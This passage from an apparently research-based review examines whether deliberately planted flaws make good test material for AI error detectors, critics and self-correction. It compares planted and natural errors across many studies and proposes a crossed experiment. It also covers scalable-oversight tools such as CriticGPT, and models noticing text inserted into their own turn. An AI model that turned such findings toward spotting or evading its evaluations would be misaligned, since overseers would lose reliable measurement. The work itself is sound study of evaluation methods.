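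The lower-difficulty argument assumes that planted flaws are no harder to catch than natural ones. For these reviewers, the planted flaws were harder, so a low score on the inserted bugs could underestimate how many natural bugs they would catch.

The AI critics also seem to have done more than notice signs of editing. McAleese and colleagues trained other models to tell altered from unaltered code, and small models struggled. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

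### The comparisons side by side

The table includes comparisons from earlier sections. Higher numbers mean better performance in every row that has them.

| Comparison | Planted flaws | Natural flaws | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Gemini-3-Pro-Preview marks false words | F1 0.64 | F1 0.10 | Many descriptions in the natural set had no errors, and error boundaries were less definite |
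| *Beyond Imitation*: MLR reviews papers | 73% for main claims, 41% overall | 26% or 16% | Field, length, kind of error and vague explanations |
| Mahmud: 12 models review circuit code | 98.2% caught | 94.4% caught | Each planted bug was one small change, and tests had already found the natural ones |
| The database study: a system withholds wrong answers | 70% to 90% withheld | 43.7% withheld | The kinds of error, and the system also withheld many correct answers |
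| Sonwane and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 repairs bugs | 54.6% repaired | 41.4% repaired | The task was repair, and the natural bugs came with much larger code changes |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu: the DRIFT detector on HaluEval questions | AUROC 0.96 | AUROC 0.62 | A different model wrote the answers, and other figures in the paper conflict |
| McAleese and colleagues: people review code | Complete reviews less common | Complete reviews more common | Contractors aimed for subtle bugs, and people had already caught the natural ones |

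Most of these comparisons suggest that planted flaws are easier to detect, but none varies only the flaw's origin. The gaps also vary too much for a standard correction. Gemini's score on planted errors is more than six times its score on real ones, while the circuit reviewers' catch rates for planted and real errors differ by less than four percentage points.

Comparing scores across unrelated collections is less reliable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report AUROCs of 0.85 to 1.00 for some methods on collections where they say the prompt reveals the answer, but only 0.43 to 0.57 for all 22 methods on RAGTruth, which contains natural errors. These collections also differ in task, length and labelling. *Mycelium* argues that scores are directly comparable only if such features are similar enough.

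The RAGTruth result is also imprecise. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on about 100 responses, a fifth of their 500. With that many, a rough calculation gives a 95% margin of error of 0.12 for an AUROC near 0.5, so a detector that scored 0.57 could be no better than chance or moderately good.

Another limit is that the natural errors often come from weaker models. *OptArgus* left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro out of the natural part of its benchmark because they would have made too few mistakes on its 484 problems. A comparison based on weaker models' errors may not hold for the rarer errors of stronger ones.

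### Good at picking the top group, poor at ordering it

A test can give scores that are much too high and still rank evaluators correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings on planted and real errors using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation for F1 was 0.856, and they conclude that planted errors can show how models compare on real ones. Recalculating it from the rounded scores for all 15 systems gives 0.87, which is close to the reported value.

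Much of that agreement comes from the difference between strong and weak systems. The same seven systems score highest on both sets, but among those seven the correlation is only about 0.37. Some of the drop is inevitable, because their scores on real errors range only from 0.08 to 0.13, and a difference of 0.01 may be chance.

The planted set was still useful for choosing a model. Its top scorer, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, ranked second on real errors, scoring 0.12 to Qwen3.5-397B's 0.13. The planted set was less accurate for Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked fourteenth on planted errors but tied with GPT-5.4 for eighth on real ones. A developer who screened models this way would have dropped Claude and kept GPT-5.4.

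In *Beyond Imitation*, MLR is clearly best on both kinds of error. The three older systems are almost identical on planted contradictions, at 6.0% to 6.5%. On withdrawn papers, AgentReview found a similar problem in 39 and LLM-Review in only 11. A developer who saw only the planted results would have no reason to prefer AgentReview. But the order of AgentReview and AI Reviewer depends on how strictly the judge matches problems, so the withdrawn papers don't give a settled ranking either.

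These results fit with Qiu and colleagues' finding that planted errors ranked models poorly when most of the models had similar scores. Planted flaws seem good enough to eliminate weak evaluators. Choosing between two evaluators that score within a few points of each other requires natural flaws, and probably a lot of them.

### Training on errors in the wrong places

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained three small models to notice and fix mistakes in their own working when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by a sentence admitting a mistake and then the correct step. The researchers trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

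In the test, each model had to continue a solution that had been cut off just after its first error. Some of the errors were planted. Others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions, so they were close to the mistakes the model would make itself.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
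| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, the model often failed to correct errors it had recognised. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the wrong step.

The planted errors were not obviously unrealistic. For each model, Wu and colleagues took 100 natural errors in multiplication and generated 10,000 planted errors for each affected step. For 95% to 99% of the natural errors, at least one planted error matched exactly. This standard is lenient, because an error that the process produces once in 10,000 attempts would still meet it about 63% of the time. Wu and colleagues also ran this check only on multiplication, while the largest drop was in Sudoku.

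A stricter measure is how often the process produces the exact natural error. It did so more than 15% of the time for about 70% of the errors with Qwen2.5 and about 30% with Gemma 3. Qwen2.5 also had the smaller drop in recognition. This is what one would expect if a closer match helps, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the remaining problem is context. They planted errors at random steps, but models make mistakes at the steps that are difficult for them. A model that gets a step wrong may also be unable to check it.

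Suppose a set of solutions has 80 easy steps and 20 hard ones, and an evaluator catches 90% of the errors in easy steps and 30% of those in hard ones. If a researcher plants errors at random, the evaluator will catch 78% of them. If a model instead makes natural errors in 1% of the easy steps and 30% of the hard ones, most of its errors will be in hard steps, and the evaluator will catch only 37% of the model's errors. The detection rate falls by about half because the errors are in different places, even if every planted error looks exactly like a natural one.

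The same applies to tests. For results on planted flaws to predict performance in use, the flaws need to match both how and where models go wrong. One way to match where they go wrong is to have a model attempt the same problem many times and plant the flaw at a step where those attempts often fail.

### Critics and detectors that did improve

McAleese and colleagues had better results with planted bugs, which made up most of the training data for their critic, CriticGPT. On natural bugs, a basic version of CriticGPT was more likely to cover all the serious problems than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and it made fewer false or trivial complaints. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug.

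The reason may have little to do with how realistic the planted bugs were. People agreed more about which critique was better when the code had a known bug, because they could check whether each critique had found it. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the training signal was noisier without known bugs.

Training on planted bugs also taught the basic CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than the standard ChatGPT. A search procedure that generated several critiques and favoured longer ones made it more thorough again.

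*HalluGen* (2025) gives a similarly mixed result for the false details that can look real when software restores degraded medical or other images. A detector trained only on planted false details had an AUROC of 0.73 on natural ones. On planted details, it scored 0.91 when they conflicted with the original measurement and 0.77 when they didn't. If most of the natural errors were of the harder kind, the detector did almost as well on them as on comparable planted ones.

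In the most striking success, Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on planted errors, then tested it on 1,161 ordinary peer reviews in which people had found 20 false statements about the reviewed papers. The detector caught all 20. This is strong evidence that it can find natural errors, although a detector that catches 86% of them would still catch all 20 about one time in 20.

The detector also had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, it flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 flawed ones, so only about 7% of its warnings were right. An editor would still have only about 270 reviews to check instead of 1,161.

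The false-alarm rate was much lower in the tests with planted errors. A version of the detector trained on reviews from the same conference flagged about 4% of unaltered reviews, a figure calculated from the published scores. Those reviews may have been unusually clean, because Lin and colleagues had kept only ones that agreed with the summary written for the final decision. Ordinary reviews contain more that can cause false alarms. For example, some quote an exaggerated claim from the paper, and the detector flags it as the reviewer's error.

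This part of the problem is relatively easy to fix. A search of more than a thousand reviews found 20 natural errors, so over 98% of ordinary reviews had no such error. A developer can therefore run the detector on a random sample of ordinary reviews, treat nearly every warning as a false alarm, and raise the cut-off until the number of false alarms is acceptable. The developer would then need natural errors only to find out how many the stricter detector misses.

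## Are flaws written by AI models easier for AI models to find?

The available studies don't settle whether flaws written by AI models are easier for AI models to find. Several show that AI models are unusually bad at catching their own natural mistakes. Planted flaws are different because the model that writes them usually starts from a correct response. In the closest test with planted flaws, the models that had written the flaws had no clear advantage in finding them, but those models had first discarded the flaws they could find.

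The question matters because the same model often both plants the errors and judges the answers, as GPT-5.2 did in Khairy and colleagues' study of meeting assistants.

A model might easily find flaws it planted because it recognises its own wording, which could stand out in a response that someone else wrote. It might also plant the same kinds of errors that it checks for. For example, a model asked to plant a subtle bug may choose a loop that stops one step early, and may look for exactly that when asked to find bugs.

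There are also reasons to expect a model's own flaws to be harder for it to find. A model tends to write words that it assigns a high probability, so its flaws may contain few of the surprising words that can reveal an edit. It may be too ready to accept text that resembles its own. And a gap in its knowledge can cause it both to make a mistake and to miss that mistake when checking.

These explanations predict different things for planted and natural flaws:

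| If a model ... | Its own planted flaws should be ... | Its own natural mistakes should be ... |
|---|---|---|
| recognises its own wording | easier to find, if someone else wrote the rest of the response | no easier, because the whole response has the same wording |
| comes up with the same errors when planting and checking | easier to find | little affected |
| accepts text that resembles its own | harder to find | harder to find |
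| lacks the knowledge to spot the error | little affected, because it started from a correct response | harder to find |

The last row has an exception. If an expert wrote the correct response to a problem the model can't solve, the model can alter a step and still be unable to spot the change later.

### Separating the writer from the difficulty

Comparing a model's results on its own flaws with its results on other flaws isn't enough, because some writers produce easier flaws than others. Suppose that models A and B each plant flaws and then look for both sets:

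| | Flaws written by A | Flaws written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A finds | 70% | 60% |
| B finds | 50% | 55% |

A finds more of its own flaws than B does, but A may simply be the better detector. A also finds more of its own flaws than of B's, but A's flaws may simply be easier. The *own-model contrast* removes both explanations:

(70 + 55 − 60 − 50) / 2 = 7.5 percentage points.

The average detection rate is 62.5% when a model looks for flaws it wrote and 55% when it looks for flaws the other model wrote, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Each detector and each writer contributes equally to both averages, so the effects of a generally good detector or a generally easy set of flaws cancel out.

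The result is an average over A and B. To estimate each model's advantage separately, a researcher needs a third detector that is unrelated to either. If model C finds 58% of A's flaws and 54% of B's, then A's flaws are 4 points easier for an outsider. A finds its own flaws 10 points more often than B's, so about 6 of those points are an advantage specific to A. B finds its own flaws 5 points more often than A's, even though its own are 4 points harder, so its advantage is about 9 points.

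The contrast can't reveal an advantage that all models share. If models A and B both plant the same typical errors and look for them, each will find the other's flaws as easily as its own. The contrast will be zero, even if both models would do much worse on flaws written by people.

### Can models recognise their own text?

In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and found that the best detector of those articles was Grover itself, after some training for the task. Grover had to tell AI-written articles from human-written ones, without having to find false statements in either. Even so, people often take the result as a reason to suspect that models easily find the flaws they planted themselves.

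Newer models don't show a consistent advantage even at recognising their own text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from 2023 to 2026 each write 1,000 texts on the same topics as 1,000 human-written ones. Every model then judged whether a person or a machine wrote each text. None of the 15 got its best score on its own texts.

Every model was both a writer and a detector, so accuracy on a model's own texts can be compared with accuracy on other models' texts. The eight models from 2026 averaged 91.3% on their own texts and 91.5% on one another's, a difference of −0.2 points. For the five models that Yuan and colleagues assign to 2024 and 2025, the difference was −1.7 points.

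Individual models varied more. MiMo V2.5 Pro was 5.9 points more accurate on its own texts than on those of the other 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best detector overall but did worse on its own texts than on any other model's. Three other detectors also did worst on Gemini's texts, so part of Gemini's lower accuracy on its own texts comes from how it writes.

A planted flaw may change only a few words, which gives a detector much less text to examine than a whole article. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice shorter insertions in their own side of a conversation. They started with harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that the model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice, as if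 the model had written it, and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from elsewhere.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these opposing insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Further experiments suggested that style mismatches mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether it returned to its original answer.

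The inserted text stated a preference and contained no factual error, so these results are weak evidence about finding flaws. But they show that a capable model can notice inserted text without raising false alarms, and an evaluator with that ability might also notice a planted sentence this way. The cue can also be superficial. In another experiment, the testing software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Claude mentioned the tags when it explained why the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

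In *Sleight of Word*, the word-swapping test described at the start, Cetoli found that surprisal rose in every model, but fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that someone had substituted a word. Models that mentioned the odd word often described it as a typo or their own joke, or attributed it to the user's question.

The rise in a model's surprisal was also a poor predictor of how often it remarked on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest average rise, 0.54, but remarked on the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% with a rise of only 0.18. So even if a model's probabilities differ between its own edits and other people's, its verdicts may not reflect that. However, the models were not told to look for mistakes, so an evaluator might behave differently.

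### The same error in someone else's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models often correct an error when it appears in a user's message but continue past the same error when it appears in their own reply. In the simplest example, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The study measures this difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

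Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message would reach it only about 28% of the time when the same error was in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't start to on their own.

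The models being tested hadn't written the errors in either version, so this isn't evidence about authorship. Tsui limits the claim to the error's place in the conversation. That place also affects what the model does next. It is likely to respond to a wrong statement from a user, but to continue a half-finished reply.

An evaluator normally receives the response it must judge as part of a request, even if the same model wrote it. This is the favourable condition in Tsui's experiment, so most tests of evaluators should avoid this blind spot, although it may still affect an AI agent that checks its own work as it goes.

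Presenting models' real mistakes as a user's did little to help the models catch them. In Tsui's test, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had earlier made and left uncorrected. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Why models miss their own natural mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full crossed test, and it uses natural errors. Six small models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

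The statistical analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are. All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A model that accepted 60% of comparable wrong answers from others would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.3, and about 93% at 8.5.

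The models' general preference for their own answers explains part of this. In a smaller experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers. But the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0).

Missing knowledge probably explains much of the rest, since a model that would give the same wrong answer again has little basis for rejecting it. Jin and colleagues had models answer some of the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and 75.7% repeated the old error or were compatible with it.

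The problem extends to related models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family from the solver. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

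Question difficulty may explain some of that pattern. When a strong model is wrong, the question is usually hard for it, but many of the wrong answers it receives from weaker models are to questions it could easily solve. Difficulty may also explain part of the result in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which found that three reasoning models were worse at critiquing their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, scoring 36% lower on its own.

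For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the JudgeBench scores reported earlier give an own-model contrast of (56.6 + 44.8 − 53.9 − 64.3)/2, or −8.4 points, on natural errors. Tan and colleagues chose the questions in a way that puts the writer at a disadvantage. But any collection of natural errors selects for questions that the writer gets wrong, so a model has the same disadvantage when it checks its own work in practice.

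None of this shows that a model would miss flaws it had planted. A model that changes a correct 300 mg to 450 mg may still be able to do the multiplication that exposes the error.

### Two writers and five detectors in FLAWS

*FLAWS* provides more direct evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each inserted errors into machine-learning papers, each error meant to undermine one of the paper's main claims. The collection has 448 papers with Gemini's errors and 265 with GPT-5's. Five models each read every paper and listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper. The table gives the share of inserted errors that appeared anywhere in a model's list.

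| Detector | Gemini's errors | GPT-5's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% | 9.5 points |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% | 11.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% | 6.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% | 13.1 points |

Errors planted by Gemini were easier to find for the three models that planted none, by an average of 9.1 points. The difference for Gemini was almost the same, so it was not especially good at finding its own errors. GPT-5 did somewhat worse on its own errors than this average would predict.

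The own-model contrast is (23.4 + 30.9 − 44.0 − 13.6)/2, or about −1.7 points, with a rough 95% margin of error of ±5 points, so a small advantage or disadvantage is possible. Using odds instead of percentages makes the contrast very slightly positive.

The way the researchers selected the errors makes this result hard to interpret. Each writer model first discarded errors that it rated too easy. It then searched the altered papers for the remaining errors, having been told that each paper contained one, and the researchers removed those it found. Gemini found 47% of its errors in this search and GPT-5 found 53%.

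As with the Python bugs that GPT-4 had missed, this selection puts the model that did the filtering at a disadvantage. The filtering could have removed a real advantage that the model had in finding flaws it wrote itself.

Filtering may also explain why GPT-5's errors seem harder for every detector to find. Only 5% of its original errors survived the whole process, compared with 32% of Gemini's. The researchers raise this possibility. They also excluded each model's results on its own errors from the main ranking of detectors.

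*FLAWS* also contains no errors written by people. Its results are therefore compatible with all five models finding AI-written errors easier than human ones.

### Bugs from people and bugs from models

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI bugs in the same kinds of program. It starts with 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming competitions and 1,361 corrected ones. GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each added one bug to every program, following the same instructions. The dataset contains 11,851 programs with a human bug, an AI bug or both.

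The published experiments cover only 135 of these programs. In those experiments, programs with both kinds of bug were the hardest to repair, and the model being tested repaired none of the 15 written in C++. But these mixed programs have at least two bugs, so they should be harder to repair whoever wrote the bugs. A fair comparison would include programs with two human-written bugs. The C++ sample is also small, and a model that could repair 18% of such programs would still fail on all 15 about one time in 20.

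The paper gives no figures on whether models find AI-written bugs more easily than human ones. The human bugs are natural mistakes and the AI bugs are planted, so any difference could come from who wrote the bugs or from whether they were planted. Granger and colleagues checked that the altered programs had valid syntax, but not that every added bug made a program fail.

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that every model it tested repaired a larger share of real security vulnerabilities than of artificial ones. Sonwane and colleagues found the reverse for Claude and GPT-5, which repaired more planted bugs than accidental ones. Both studies measured repair, and neither separates the effect of who wrote the bug from the effect of whether it was planted.

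In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) found that AI-written misinformation can be harder for people and automatic detectors to spot than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. This suggests that AI wording can make a false claim more convincing. But finding one error in a mostly correct response is a different task, and the detectors of 2023 were much weaker than current models.

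### What this does to studies of AI assistants

Many researchers study whether an AI assistant helps people find mistakes. If the assistant is unusually good at finding model-written flaws, the results of a study that uses those flaws will overstate how much the assistant helps.

Suppose a person alone finds 40% of the flaws in a test. The assistant finds a share *a* of them, and the person accepts 75% of its correct warnings. If the two work independently, together they find

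1 − 0.6 × (1 − 0.75*a*).

The gain then depends heavily on whose flaws are in the test. These are invented rates for one assistant:

| Flaws in the test | Assistant finds | Person with assistant finds | Gain over 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by the same model as the assistant | 80% | 76% | 36 points |
| Planted by people | 50% | 62.5% | 22.5 points |
| Natural mistakes by the same model as the assistant | 30% | 53.5% | 13.5 points |

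Randomly assigning people to work with or without the assistant makes the comparison fair for the flaws in the test, but the 36-point gain would still be far larger than the gain from using the assistant to check that model's ordinary work.

The bias can also go the other way. In McAleese and colleagues' study, human contractors planted the bugs, so the AI critics had no advantage from familiar wording. The contractors preferred bugs that a critic had sometimes missed, which would make a similar critic look less helpful than it is.

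Detection rates for models alone can't replace a study with people. *FLAWS* proposes that reviewers check the passages that a model highlights. GPT-5 had the highest detection rate in the test, but it listed an average of about 8.5 passages per paper and included the planted error 39.1% of the time. Reviewers would have to check roughly 22 passages for each planted error they reached, although some of the others might point to real problems in the paper. The detection rate also doesn't measure whether a reviewer would recognise the error.

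### An experiment that would answer the question

A better experiment would give the same correct responses to model A, model B, and human experts. Each would follow the same instructions to plant one flaw of a given type at a given point in every response. A simple program could also plant flaws. Taşaltı and colleagues used one that replaces a correct number with a similar wrong one, for example by changing one digit or swapping two. No model chooses the wording of these flaws, so they provide a useful baseline.

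The original responses should come from people or from a model unrelated to A and B. If A had written them, A's edits would blend in and B's might stand out. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which tests models on security flaws planted in existing code, warns that planting can cause sudden style changes that models rely on.

The flaws also need to be equally serious and equally plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that when a model saw wrong answers it hadn't produced, it changed 75% of the most plausible ones, 93% of less plausible ones and 99% of unrelated ones. If A's errors are more obvious than people's, every detector will find them more easily.

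Experts who don't know who wrote each flaw could rate its severity and plausibility, so that the researcher can compare flaws with similar ratings. The researcher shouldn't match flaws by how often A or B finds them, or let either model filter them, because that would remove the effect the experiment is meant to measure. People should read a sample from each writer before anyone calculates a contrast, since Ballı's apparent interaction between writer and judge turned out to come from cut-off text.

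Models A and B, an unrelated model and a group of people would then look for all the flaws and say where each one is. Each writer should also make neutral edits, to check whether detectors are just recognising the writer's editing. Suppose A detects 70% of its own flaws and 60% of B's, but also flags 20% of its own neutral edits and 5% of B's. The earlier correction formula reduces A's detection rates to 62.5% and 57.9%, so the gap between them falls from 10 points to less than 5.

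Finding an advantage that all models share requires human results as a baseline. Suppose models find 64% of AI-written flaws and 50% of human-written ones. That 14-point gap might only mean that the AI-written flaws are easier. If people find 45% and 41% of the same flaws, their gap is 4 points, and the other 10 points would be specific to AI detectors.

For the own-model contrast, about 330 flaws from each writer would give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 7.5 points, assuming the detectors' results are independent. Fewer flaws would be needed if the detectors tended to find the same ones, as they probably would. Testing several pairs of models would be better than testing one, because the text-recognition results differed so much from model to model.

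The researcher should also test A and B on their own natural mistakes and on each other's. The studies of natural errors suggest that this contrast would be negative. If it were, and the contrast for planted flaws were positive, a developer who used one model both to plant flaws and to find them would record a high score for an evaluator that is especially poor at catching that model's real mistakes.
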